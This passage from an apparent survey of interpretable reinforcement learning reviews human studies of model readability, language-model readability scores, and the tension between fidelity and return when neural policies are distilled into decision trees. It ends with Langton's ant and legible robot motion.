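The larger and better controlled experiments are about classifiers and similar models, which make separate predictions and don't act over time. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and kept 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. Participants read sets of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. A rule might say that an alien who is calm wants dairy or vegetables. The researchers chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

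People did three tasks with the rules. They predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would change the answer. In MountainCar, the last task would be like asking whether the car would still push right if it were rolling left. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and varied one or two kinds of complexity at a time. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to reach a correct answer:

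| Change | Food: seconds | Medicine: seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more newly defined concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing concepts into the rules instead of defining them separately | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| Each input appearing once more | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Asking about a changed fact instead of a prediction (rule-length experiment) | +13.7 | +21.0 |

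Of the kinds of complexity in the rules themselves, new concepts added the most time. By these estimates, going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten adds about nine. The effect of repeating inputs was too small to distinguish from zero. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier paper on the same kinds of complexity, has similar results, with each new concept adding between 4.6 and 8.4 seconds.

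This is a problem for measures that only count parts. A separately defined concept adds one to a line count, like any other line, but takes readers about five times as much effort.

People were slower when concepts had their own definitions, which is more surprising. Programmers usually expect the opposite, because a named concept shortens every rule that uses it. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. The experiment's design probably contributed too, because each question concerned a different alien, so participants had to learn a concept and then had little chance to benefit from knowing it. Lage and colleagues also cite work by Schmid and others in which people sometimes followed a program faster when it used intermediate concepts they recognised.

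None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this made people take longer when the rules were difficult instead of making more mistakes. Someone with a deadline might make more mistakes. Participants did make more errors on questions about a changed fact than on predictions, and they also took longer. Silva's study and ReShap only used prediction, the quickest of the three tasks for Lage's participants, so their results may not apply to someone who wants to know what would have changed an agent's decision.

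The survey behind Virgolin's interpretability score for mathematical formulas also tested two abilities. Half of each person's questions asked them to calculate an output. For example, (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) is about −41 when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The other half asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether its value stays within limits. Virgolin and colleagues combined the two sets of answers before fitting their score, assuming that both were equally good signs of interpretability, so the score can't show whether long formulas are harder to calculate, harder to understand or both. They also generated the formulas at random, so the variables meant as little to participants as Feature 13 does in Ms. Pac-Man.

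### Easier to predict but no easier to correct

People often want to understand a model so that they can follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether understanding helps them do this, in a series of experiments with 3,800 people. The models all made the same predictions of house prices and differed only in how many inputs they used and whether participants could see how they worked.

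This design avoids a weakness of Silva's study, where the three policies differed in behavior as well as appearance. Here, any effect must come from what people saw. As expected, participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them. People who could see the model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than people who couldn't. The researchers think the extra information overloaded those who saw it.

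The clear model with few inputs did well when judged by a tracing test, but showing people how a model worked made them worse at catching errors. This result comes from single price estimates, and the effect could be weaker or stronger when people supervise an agent. A supervisor can see an agent's mistakes build up over several steps, which may make them easier to spot. But someone watching a driverless car has only seconds to react, and reading a rule takes attention away from the road. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with a policy, so it would be unwise to assume that people supervise an agent better when its policy is readable.

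Trust is not a reliable sign of understanding either. Lage and colleagues describe a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and others, in which overly detailed explanations made people trust the system more but also rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust. So a high trust rating for a decision tree might be a good sign or a warning, depending on whether the tree deserves that trust. A test would have to include some bad policies and check whether people trust them less.

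### When people prefer the larger model

Lage and colleagues cite two earlier works, one by Allahyari and Lavesson and one by Elomaa, which found that people sometimes consider larger models more interpretable. This suggests that simplicity does not always help. For more detail on comparisons between types of model, they refer readers to a 2014 survey by Freitas.

One likely reason, which Doshi-Velez and Kim raised about experts, is that a very small model can leave out things the reader knows are relevant. Incomplete explanations can also make a system harder to understand. Lage and colleagues summarise a study by Kulesza and others in which people needed explanations that covered the whole of a recommendation system to form an accurate picture of how it worked. A three-comparison tree for Ms. Pac-Man may be easy to trace because it leaves out most of what the agent does.

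People's preferences also depend on the form of a model. Hayete and Bienkowska found that people preferred ordinary decision trees to oblique ones. An oblique tree can need far fewer nodes, as in MountainCar, so counting nodes may favour the type people like less. In other studies that Lage and colleagues list, people preferred decision trees to tables for games, but preferred tables for credit scoring and were more accurate with them. This supports the view that researchers should define interpretability separately for each domain.

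People's preferences are weaker evidence of understanding than their answers. In Lage's experiments, participants' ratings of a question's difficulty closely followed the time they took to answer it. But participants earned more per hour if they finished sooner, so they may have disliked slow questions for that reason.

### Language models as readers

Some researchers use language models in place of human readers. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis designed a test, called LINT, that uses three copies of the language model GPT-4. The first reads a program and explains it in ordinary language. The second checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon. The third receives only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to write the program again. The score for a set of n programs is

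LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, π′)

where π is an original program, π′ is the rebuilt version and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. If two rebuilt policies choose the original's action in 90% and 70% of states, the score for the pair is 0.8. The third model makes five attempts at each program, and only the best one counts.

LINT bans jargon because a language model could otherwise dictate any program line by line, even a neural network with all its weights. The explanation may still contain numbers. For the nine-number rule in MountainCar, an explanation that listed all nine weights in plain English would allow a perfect copy but give a person little insight. An explanation that said "push the way the car is moving" would give much more insight, but it would score lower because the rebuilt program would escape from a start at −0.41, where the original gets stuck. LINT measures how much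 of a program's behaviour is preserved when the program is rebuilt from an ordinary-language description, which overlaps with human understanding but isn't the same.

To validate the score, the researchers tested it on deliberately obfuscated code. They compared each of ten simple programs, such as one that calculates factorials, with a winning entry for the same problem from a contest for unreadable code. They also added useless lines to 20 computer-written and 10 human-written policies for the strategy game MicroRTS. The scores fell as the obfuscation increased.

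The MicroRTS result is weak support because adding useless lines makes a program longer, so a line count would have ranked the versions in the same order. The contest entries are more informative. One of them lists the subsets of a set in four dense lines, while the readable version takes thirteen. A line count would rank the unreadable version as simpler, but LINT ranks such programs in the opposite order. Training data may have helped GPT-4 somewhat, since these are textbook problems. The validation also involved no human readers, and Bashir and colleagues say user studies should remain the gold standard.

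They warn that a language model may know more than the intended audience, such as beginners who want to learn the game from the policy. It may also know less if the program uses an unfamiliar language. A language model also doesn't share the limits of human memory that justify counting leaves, so it could probably trace a 340-leaf tree without difficulty. The score also depends on which model reads the program. A stronger model than GPT-4 would probably rebuild more of the obfuscated programs, which would raise their scores even though people would find them no easier to read. Scores from different years are therefore hard to compare.

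*Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses many short questions, instead of one long one, to test regression models, which predict a number from several inputs. Pass rates varied widely by type of question, which a single simulatability score would not show. The pass rate was 90% for predicting the output when every input was non-zero, but 27% for working out how the output changes when two inputs change together, and 26% for counterfactual questions about models with many inactive inputs. The tests use different models, which may explain part of the gap, but people in Lage's experiments also found questions about changes harder than predictions.

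Language models are probably most useful for ruling out hard-to-understand policies before a study with people. If a strong language model can't explain what a short program does, most people will struggle too. A high score is less informative, because the model may have used knowledge that people lack or worked through more detail than they would. But if a language model will read the policy in practice, for example to monitor an agent, the score measures the relevant ability, as long as the test uses the same model.

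### Which kinds of simplicity help, and with what

The evidence supports some kinds of simplicity for some tasks:

| Simplification | Task | Effect on people | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons instead of weighted sums | Predicting an agent's action | Faster, and they like it better | Weak: 15 people, small policies, no accuracy figures (Silva and colleagues) |
| Fewer new concepts | Predicting, checking, judging the effect of a change | Clearly faster | Good for rules about unfamiliar subjects, untested for agents (Lage and colleagues) |
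| Fewer or shorter lines | The same tasks | Somewhat faster | As above |
| Fewer inputs in a visible model | Predicting the output | More accurate | Strong for price estimates, untested for agents (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) |
| Fewer inputs in a visible model | Following good advice | No improvement | As above |
| A shallow tree with unnamed inputs | Understanding what the agent responds to | Unlikely to help | An argument from what the tree contains, with no experiment (*ReShap*) |

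Designers who want people to be able to trace a decision have some reason to prefer small trees, and more reason to avoid concepts that readers don't know. The evidence gives no reason to expect that a smaller policy will be enough for people to catch an agent's mistakes. Designers who want that would do better to test it directly, by planting some bad actions and counting how many people notice them.

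An inexpensive experiment could settle part of the question about names. Researchers could give two groups the same tree for LunarLander, with labels such as "vertical velocity" for one group and "Feature 4" for the other. Both groups could predict an action, say what would change it, and pick out an action likely to crash the craft. The two versions would have the same number of leaves and take the same number of steps, and the one without names would take up fewer bytes. If the group with names did better, the cause would be something none of these proxies measures.

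## Replacing an agent with a readable one, or explaining the agent as it is

A decision tree that copies a network has to suit its purpose as well as be easy to read. If the tree will drive a car in the network's place, it has to drive well. But if the network keeps driving and people read the tree to understand the network, the tree has to make the same choices as the network, including the bad ones. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that researchers often confuse these two goals and then misjudge their results.

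### Return for a replacement, fidelity for an explanation

The argument goes back to the 1990s, when researchers tried to extract readable rules from neural networks. They judged the rules partly by fidelity (how often the rules agree with the network) and partly by accuracy (how often the rules are right). In 2004, Zhou pointed out that these two measures conflict whenever the network makes mistakes. Bewley writes them as

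fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(f_W(x), f_B(x))]

accuracy = 1 − E[ℓ(f_W(x), h(x))]

where f_W(x) is the readable model's answer for input x, f_B(x) is the black box's answer and h(x) is the correct answer. The loss ℓ is 0 if two answers match and at most 1 if they differ, and E is the average over a set of test inputs.

Suppose a network mistakes a harmless mole for a cancer. Rules that correct this mistake are more accurate than rules that repeat it, but have lower fidelity to the network. Zhou advised choosing one measure and ignoring the other. Someone who plans to discard the network should want accuracy, while someone who plans to keep it should want fidelity. The second person should worry if the rules outperform the network, because such rules hide some of its faults.

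Agents make the problem worse. A mole is either cancerous or not, but nobody has labelled the correct action for every state in MountainCar, and several actions may be equally good. Bewley therefore replaces accuracy with the return that the readable policy can expect:

V̄_W = E[V_W(s)]

Here V_W is the readable policy's value function, and V̄_W is its average over the states that this policy encounters when it is in control. A high V̄_W doesn't imply high fidelity, and neither does a return equal to the network's, because two policies can earn the same return with different actions.

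Small disagreements also build up over an episode. One different action puts the surrogate in a state the network would not have reached, where the surrogate may choose differently again. Researchers call this drift into different states "covariate shift".

### A corridor with one pit

Take a corridor of 20 squares. An agent starts on square 1 and moves forward one square per step, either by walking or by jumping. Just after square 15 there is a pit. Walking into it ends the episode with a return of 0, while jumping clears it. An agent that gets past square 20 earns a return of 1. The original agent jumps at square 15 and walks everywhere else. Three simpler policies could serve as its surrogate:

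| Policy | Comparisons in its tree | Fidelity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: jump only at square 15 | 2 | 100% | 1 |
| Always walk | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Jump from square 15 onwards | 1 | 75% | 1 |
| Always jump | 0 | 5% | 1 |

The policy that always walks is wrong on only one square, but it falls into the pit every time. The policy that jumps from square 15 onwards is wrong on five squares, but its extra jumps there are harmless and it always reaches the end. Fidelity and return therefore rank these surrogates in opposite orders.

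Any readable policy that clears the pit can replace the agent. As an explanation of the agent, "it always walks" is 95% accurate but leaves out the jump over the pit, which is the only thing the agent had to learn. "It jumps from square 15 onwards" includes that jump but would lead an engineer to expect five jumps that never happen.

Fidelity also depends on which states are counted. Bewley distinguishes the states the original agent visits, those the surrogate visits, and those someone picks because they matter. Suppose the corridor has a low wall after square 15 instead of a pit, and an agent that walks into the wall stays where it is until the episode ends after 100 steps. On the squares the original agent visits, the always-walk policy still has 95% fidelity. When the always-walk policy is in control, it makes 14 moves that the original would have made and then walks into the wall 86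 times, so its fidelity is 14%. On square 15 alone, its fidelity is 0%.

By default, Bewley uses the original agent's states for an explanation, since those are the situations the agent meets in practice. But a regulator who worries about rare situations would learn little from a figure calculated from those states, because rare situations make up so little of the sample.

### The same reversal in experiments

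*ReShap* reports a real case of this reversal in LunarLander. The researchers distilled a DQN into a decision tree and into a logistic regression, a kind of linear policy. The tree matched the DQN's action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. The logistic regression matched it in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its return.

The DQN network was one of the weaker agents in the study, so a copy had room to outperform it. The logistic regression is clearly better than the tree as a replacement but slightly worse as an explanation. Its high return would lead anyone who judged the network by this copy to think that the network lands much better than it does. The study uses return as its main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. This makes sense for a replacement, but the surrogates are also meant to reflect how the network behaves, and a high return is no evidence of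 that.

Another result in the same paper shows that a perfect explanation can be a useless policy. The researchers trained a Ms. Pac-Man agent with an algorithm called A2C, and it took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. Every surrogate could match it, so these runs can't help to compare surrogates, as the researchers point out. But "it always takes action 8" is a complete and very informative explanation, because it reveals that this agent did not react to the ghosts at all.

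Qian and Zhao report similar cases from their earlier version of the method. A logistic regression for Ms. Pac-Man had 82.9% fidelity and performed poorly, while a tree for the game RoadRunner had 54.7% fidelity and slightly outperformed the network. In driving simulations that Bewley describes, the largest trees matched the original policy in at least 99.9% of new examples, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Even a 0.1% mismatch can matter a great deal if it includes the moments just before a collision.

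### How VIPER copies a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a widely used method for distilling a network into a decision tree. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained network for several episodes and record each state along with the network's action.
2. Give every recorded state the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V and Q come from the network and the minimum is over all actions a. The weight is the return that the agent would lose by taking the worst action in that state.
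3. Draw a training set from the recorded states, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Put the tree in control for several episodes. Record the states it reaches and the action the network would have taken in each, and add them to the earlier records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the best of the trees. For the Atari game Pong, the researchers used 80 rounds of ten episodes.

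Step 4 deals with covariate shift by teaching the tree what to do in states it reaches only through its own mistakes. DAgger, an older method, does this too, but weights every state equally.

In the corridor, walking and jumping lead to the same return on every square except 15, so the weight on those squares is 0. On square 15, walking loses the whole return, so the weight is 1. VIPER would train its tree on square 15 alone and so produce the policy that always jumps. This tree makes no comparisons and earns the full return, with 5% fidelity.

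Bastani and colleagues give a mathematical reason for weighting each mistake by how much return it loses. If one adds up V(s) − Q(s, a) over every step the surrogate takes in an episode, the average total is exactly the return the surrogate loses compared with the network. A plain count of disagreements has no such connection to return. They show this with a task in which one policy disagrees with the best policy just once on its route and earns nothing, while another disagrees at nearly every step and earns almost the maximum. VIPER's weights simplify V(s) − Q(s, a) by treating any wrong action as the worst one.

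The weights lead to much smaller trees. In Pong, with the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score of 21, and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. Bastani and colleagues think this is because VIPER concentrates on the states where a mistake loses a lot of reward.

VIPER produces trees meant to replace the original agent. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove statements about them, and a tree of 769 nodes is too large for most people to read anyway. In a simplified version of Pong, one 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games. A program for checking logical formulas then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The researchers added a comparison at the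 top of the tree to prevent this and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

The original network did not have this fault. That hardly matters if the tree is meant to replace the network, because the researchers could repair the tree and use it. But anyone who had read the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had the same fault.

Bewley criticises Bastani and colleagues for analysing the tree to prove properties of the network. This seems unfair, because they prove their results for the tree and say they can't know whether the network has other faults. It would be fair if the network stayed in control. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) copies networks that control several communicating agents into trees with about 1,800 to 4,200 comparisons per agent, and judges the trees by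 plain fidelity. A proof about such a tree applies to its network only in states where the two agree, and they may disagree in the dangerous ones.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) takes a method suited to replacing an agent and uses it to explain one. It trains a linear surrogate to show how a more complex trading policy behaves. The training uses the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual choice. This could work well for a trader who only cares about the decisions that make or lose money, but it is riskier for someone who wants to know what the policy does on an ordinary day, when little depends on any one action.

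### Training the readable policy directly

Weighting the states doesn't help if the network's strategy is too complicated for a small tree. Suppose a network takes a winding shortcut that would need 50 leaves to describe, while a slightly longer straight route needs only three. A three-leaf tree trained to copy the network will probably get lost, but one that learns from the reward can take the straight route. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the imitation gap.

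Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, measured the gap by calculating the best possible tree of a given size. They described the task and the tree together in a set of equations and inequalities, with yes-or-no variables for choices such as which input each comparison tests. A standard solver then searched for the tree with the highest return, and it can eventually prove that no tree of that size does better. VIPER's trees did significantly worse than the optimal ones because they used some of their few leaves on states that they never reached. In 8 of 13 tasks, an optimal tree with seven comparisons came close to the best policy of any size.

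This calculation requires a complete list of the states and the probabilities of moving between them, which most tasks don't provide. According to Xiong and colleagues, it was practical for about 1,000 to 10,000 states and for trees with at most about five to seven levels. Their own method is about ten times as fast. It alternates between evaluating the current tree and finding the best next tree given that evaluation. Each step has a guaranteed best answer, but the final tree may not be the best possible.

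*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) removed the need for a complete description. Its algorithm, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, the tree acts for about 10,000 steps, and the algorithm estimates which actions turned out better or worse than expected. It adjusts their probabilities accordingly, fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities, and keeps the new tree if it improves the training objective. A neural network helps estimate values during training but is not part of the finished policy.

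They compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. These four show how much the results varied:

| Task | DQN network (VIPER's teacher) | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 306 | 367 | 494 | 493 |
| Navigation3D | 0 | 0 | 49 | 53 |
| Pendulum | −154 | −207 | −628 | −149 |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 grid | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

VIPER did badly in Navigation3D because the DQN network it copied had learned nothing useful. DTPO, which has no teacher, did almost as well there as a network trained with PPO, the algorithm DTPO is based on. Vos and Verwer conclude that DTPO tends to beat VIPER where PPO beats DQN, and to lose where DQN beats PPO. But DTPO did badly in Pendulum and FrozenLake even though PPO did well in both. They acknowledge that DTPO can settle on a mediocre tree that no small change improves. Each average comes from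 only three training runs, and VIPER's CartPole results varied widely between runs.

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) train trees using gradients, as people do with networks. Their method, SYMPOL, always acts with an ordinary tree but treats its yes-or-no comparisons as gradual when updating it. In Pendulum, SYMPOL's trees scored −323, which was better than two sizes of distilled tree (−1,251 and −854) but worse than a network (−191). In LunarLander, SYMPOL again beat the distilled trees, but it scored only −57, while the network scored 241.

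Marton and colleagues also describe a case where reading the tree revealed a fault. In a grid world called DistShift, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. It succeeded every time, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow a wall and avoid lava directly in its way. It got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. They then retrained it with both in random positions, and the new tree could find the goal. Because the tree was the agent and not a copy of it, they knew the fault was the agent's own. The case is weaker evidence that readers will find unknown faults, because DistShift was designed to test for this kind of failure.

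Researchers have also begun to search for whole programs, using language models to write them. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) describes how the language model replaces the hand-designed rules that earlier systems used to propose new programs. In *MEMENTO* (2026), the programs control a robot arm and an agent in simulated rooms. The system tests each program, gives the results back to the language model and keeps the most successful version. Programs that the model wrote in a single attempt failed in both settings. The best program for the arm also ran on a physical robot. Selecting programs for success doesn't keep them short or clear, so someone still has to check whether people can follow the result.

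None of these directly trained policies explains an existing network. DTPO and SYMPOL train their trees without using a network's choice of actions, so a tree could choose a different action from a network in every state and still do what its designers wanted.

### Whether readability costs performance

Replacing a network with a readable policy is easiest to justify if the readable policy can perform as well. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that this is possible for one type of task, in which an agent has to cross an open space with rectangular obstacles and reach a goal in as few steps as possible.

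In two dimensions, the proof starts by extending the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adding two lines through the goal. The lines divide the free space into empty rectangles. From anywhere in a rectangle, there is a shortest path that goes first to one of its corners and then from corner to corner until it reaches the goal. If the goal is itself a corner of the rectangle, the agent can go straight there. The agent therefore has to work out only which rectangle it is in and which of at most four corners to head for. It can find the rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, much as one looks up a name in a phone book. In d dimensions, the depth of the resulting tree is

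O(log k + 2^d)

which means that it grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log k + 2^d. Doubling the number of obstacles in a flat maze therefore adds only a few comparisons per decision.

The theorem measures readability by tree depth, which makes the result look stronger than it is. With 100 obstacles, there can be 201 lines in each direction. Finding the rectangle and the corner takes about 20 comparisons, which a patient person could do by hand. But the lines can create about 40,000 rectangles, and in this construction each free rectangle needs its own part of the tree, so nobody could read the whole tree. The 2^d term also grows quickly, reaching 1,024 with ten dimensions. So the proof rules out a trade-off between return and the work needed to follow one decision in a low-dimensional maze, but it does not rule out a trade-off between return and the size of the whole policy.

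Mansour and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for all tasks. They note that nobody had found readable policies that perform as well as the networks that play Go, chess and Atari games, but that such policies might exist. They therefore say it is unknown how much worse, if at all, the best readable policies for those games would perform.

Experiments suggest that the performance lost by using a readable agent varies a great deal between tasks, as Kohler and colleagues also found with their 40,000 policies. In Vos and Verwer's experiments with DTPO and VIPER, decision trees with four leaves were enough for near-optimal play in CartPole, but a harder version, in which the agent must first swing the pole up, needed at least 64. They printed a tree for this version with a limit of 32 leaves, and concede that even this tree may be too large to interpret exactly.

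Ringer and Tokic found that trees earned much lower returns than the networks in two tasks with simulated walking robots. Trees with up to 1,024 leaves earned 5,023 in HalfCheetah, compared with 8,898 for the network, and 1,815 in Walker2d, compared with 3,917. They suspect that the limit on leaves caused the losses. The VIPER experiments support this to some extent, since a HalfCheetah tree with 9,757 nodes earned 96% of the return of the network it imitated, though that network was weaker than Ringer and Tokic's. But a tree that large loses most of the readability that was the reason for using one.

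In LunarLander, by contrast, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 and the network only 149. They suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. This makes the tree a better replacement for the network, but as an explanation it has the problem Zhou described, because it lacks a weakness that the network has.

### Pruning a tree step by step

Ringer and Tokic were mainly interested in how far they could shrink a tree after distilling it. Their most successful method runs the tree and counts how often the agent visits each node. It then removes some of the least visited nodes, runs the smaller tree and accepts the change only if the return stays above a limit. If the return falls too far, the method splits the group of nodes in half and tries again with each half, until it has found the nodes it can't remove.

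The check on return is needed because a rarely visited node can be crucial. In the corridor, the agent spends only one step in 20 on square 15, so pruning by visit count alone might remove the jump. The check also makes this a method for replacing the network rather than explaining it, because it allows cuts that make the tree less like the network as long as the return is maintained. A heavily pruned tree is therefore weaker evidence about the network than the tree it came from.

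One might expect the return to fall steadily as the tree shrinks. In LunarLanderContinuous, a version of the landing task in which the agent can vary the engines' thrust, it did not:

| Leaves | Average return | Spread (±) | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78.4% |
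| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves earned about 70 points more on average than the tree with 121. Scores spread more widely than this across episodes, so the smaller tree could easily score lower in a single episode, but the averages are more reliable. Ringer and Tokic list five trees with 116 to 126 leaves, and each earned less than any of the five listed trees with 29 to 33. Luck in the test episodes is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. Some branches in the middle-sized trees probably lowered the score once others had been pruned, and further pruning removed them.

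A designer who stopped at 121 leaves because the return had dropped would therefore have missed a better tree about a quarter of the size. But the largest tree still had the highest return, and removing one leaf from the 32-leaf tree lowered the average to 168.2. The results support testing the whole series before choosing a tree, but not a general rule that smaller trees perform better.

### Rudin's case for replacement and the problem of scale

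Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation can't be completely faithful to the opaque model, because it would then be equivalent to that model and could replace it. So it must be wrong in some cases, and users usually can't tell which. Rudin also doubts that readable models have to be much less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities.

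The corridor shows why this argument is stronger for agents. A surrogate that is wrong in 5% of states may be wrong in exactly the state that decides the outcome, and its fidelity score would not show this. If the readable policy is itself the agent, it may still fall into the pit, but anyone who reads it can see that it will. The trees for CartPole and DistShift suggest that using a readable policy as the agent is realistic for small tasks with meaningful inputs.

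The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to do the same for large agents. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), even oblique trees with 64 nodes did not match the network in the Atari game Tennis or in Walker2d. A readable policy that does may still exist, especially as the software sometimes ran out of memory while fitting oblique trees, but designers can't deploy it until someone finds it. The gap is far wider for the language models that now write software, since no decision tree or short program comes close to doing their work.

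In systems like *MEMENTO*, a large, opaque model writes the policy as a program that people can inspect, and that program then controls the robot. This works only if the task has a solution that fits in a program of reasonable length. Otherwise, people have to explain the large network as it is, for example by tracing the computations inside it.

Replacing an agent also doesn't explain why the original acted as it did. If a driverless car controlled by a neural network causes an accident, a readable policy might prevent the next one, but investigators still have to find out why the network did not brake. A new policy with a better return would not help them, and a surrogate would help only if it matched the network's actions in the moments before the crash.

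## Understanding what an agent does over time

A readable policy lets people check any single action. But much of what they want to know, such as whether the nine-number rule will get the car in MountainCar to the flag, depends on many actions in a row and on how the environment responds to each one.

### Langton's ant

Langton's ant, which Christopher Langton introduced in 1986, is a more extreme case. It has no reward and learns nothing, so it isn't a reinforcement learning agent, but its policy is short enough to memorise. The ant stands on an endless grid of white and black squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then flips the square's colour and moves forward one square.

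Suppose every square starts white. The ant turns right four times, which takes it around a block of four squares and back to where it began. That square is now black, so the ant turns left. Anyone could continue this with pencil and paper, but few people would guess the path that results. *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) describes a path that is symmetrical at times during the first 500 steps and then looks erratic until about step 10,000. After that, the ant repeats a 104-step cycle, which researchers call the highway, that carries it away along a diagonal forever.

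In simulations that start with a finite number of black squares, the ant always ends up on a highway, but as of June 2026 nobody had proved that it must. Even the longest time the ant can stay inside a small area is hard to work out. Etse proves that the ant leaves an n-by-n grid within (n + 1)! steps, which is about 40 million for a ten-by-ten grid. The exact maximum is known only for grids up to nine by nine, from a computer search.

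The same rule can also lead to very different behaviour from different starting patterns. In *Sideways on the highways*, Lutfalla (2025) studied ants on grids with more than two colours. One ant has a rule of just six turns, one for each colour. Depending on the starting pattern, the ant leaves along a diagonal, leaves horizontally or circles a rectangle that keeps growing.

Gajardo, Moreira and Goles proved in *Complexity of Langton's Ant* that the original ant can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting arrangement of squares, so no algorithm can answer every question about its path. The proof needs infinitely large starting patterns, so it doesn't apply directly to a video game with a finite memory. The ant still shows that people may have to run even a simple rule to find out what it does.

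Trained agents are often easier to predict than the ant because training favours behaviour that earns reward. People who know the average return of the 340-leaf tree for MountainCar can expect the car to reach the flag after about a hundred steps, even if they haven't followed any of the tree's decisions and can't predict the car's route.

### Reading cost per step or per episode

Kohler and colleagues measured how long a policy takes to choose one action, but left open whether researchers should add up these times over an episode. A person supervising an agent may have to read its policy again at every step. In the paper's experiments, using the total for each episode didn't change the trade-offs between interpretability and return.

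A total can mislead because the length of an episode can depend on the policy. Suppose one MountainCar tree makes 5 comparisons per action and takes 180 steps to reach the flag, while another makes 8 and takes 100 steps. The first is easier to follow per step, but the second is easier per episode, with 800 comparisons against 900. This may be fair, since the second episode is over sooner. But in CartPole, an episode lasts as long as the pole stays up, so a policy that drops the pole after 10 steps would look fifty times as interpretable as an equally simple policy that balances it for 500.

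Both ways of counting also leave out the environment. To trace an episode of MountainCar by hand, a reader has to calculate the car's new velocity and position after every action, which includes working out a cosine. Even a complete count would measure only how much work the tracing takes. A person could trace Langton's ant for 9,000 steps without realizing that it would later build a highway.

### Showing the likely course of action

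*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) explains a policy by showing what it is likely to do next. Each node in its trees is an action instead of a comparison, so a path from the top is a sequence of actions the agent may take from its current state. To build a tree, the method simulates the original policy many times from that state and groups the runs by the action chosen at each step. Each node shows how likely the agent is to reach it and the agent's expected return.

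This would suit a security analyst who has to approve an agent's response to a cyberattack, because the analyst could see several of the agent's likely moves before approving the first.

The method keeps the tree small by limiting the number of branches and not extending those that few simulated runs reach. It can therefore leave out a rare emergency, which may be what the analyst most needs to know about. The method also needs a simulator, and each tree covers only what can follow from one state. Mern and colleagues can make the agent follow the tree by restricting it to the actions shown, but this changes the policy that the tree was meant to explain.

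### Legibility and predictability

People who work next to a robot usually have no time to read a policy or a tree, so they have to understand the robot by watching it. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines two properties of motion that help them do this. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from the beginning of the movement. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

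To express these as probabilities, they assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. A cost C[ξ] measures how inefficient a trajectory ξ is, for example by its length. Among trajectories from the start to a known goal G, the observer considers costly ones exponentially less likely:

P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C[ξ])

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dragan and Srinivasa use exp(−C[ξ]) as the predictability score. For legibility, the observer has seen only the part of the trajectory from the start S to the current position Q, and applies Bayes' rule:

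P(G | ξ_S→Q) ∝ P(ξ_S→Q | G) × P(G)

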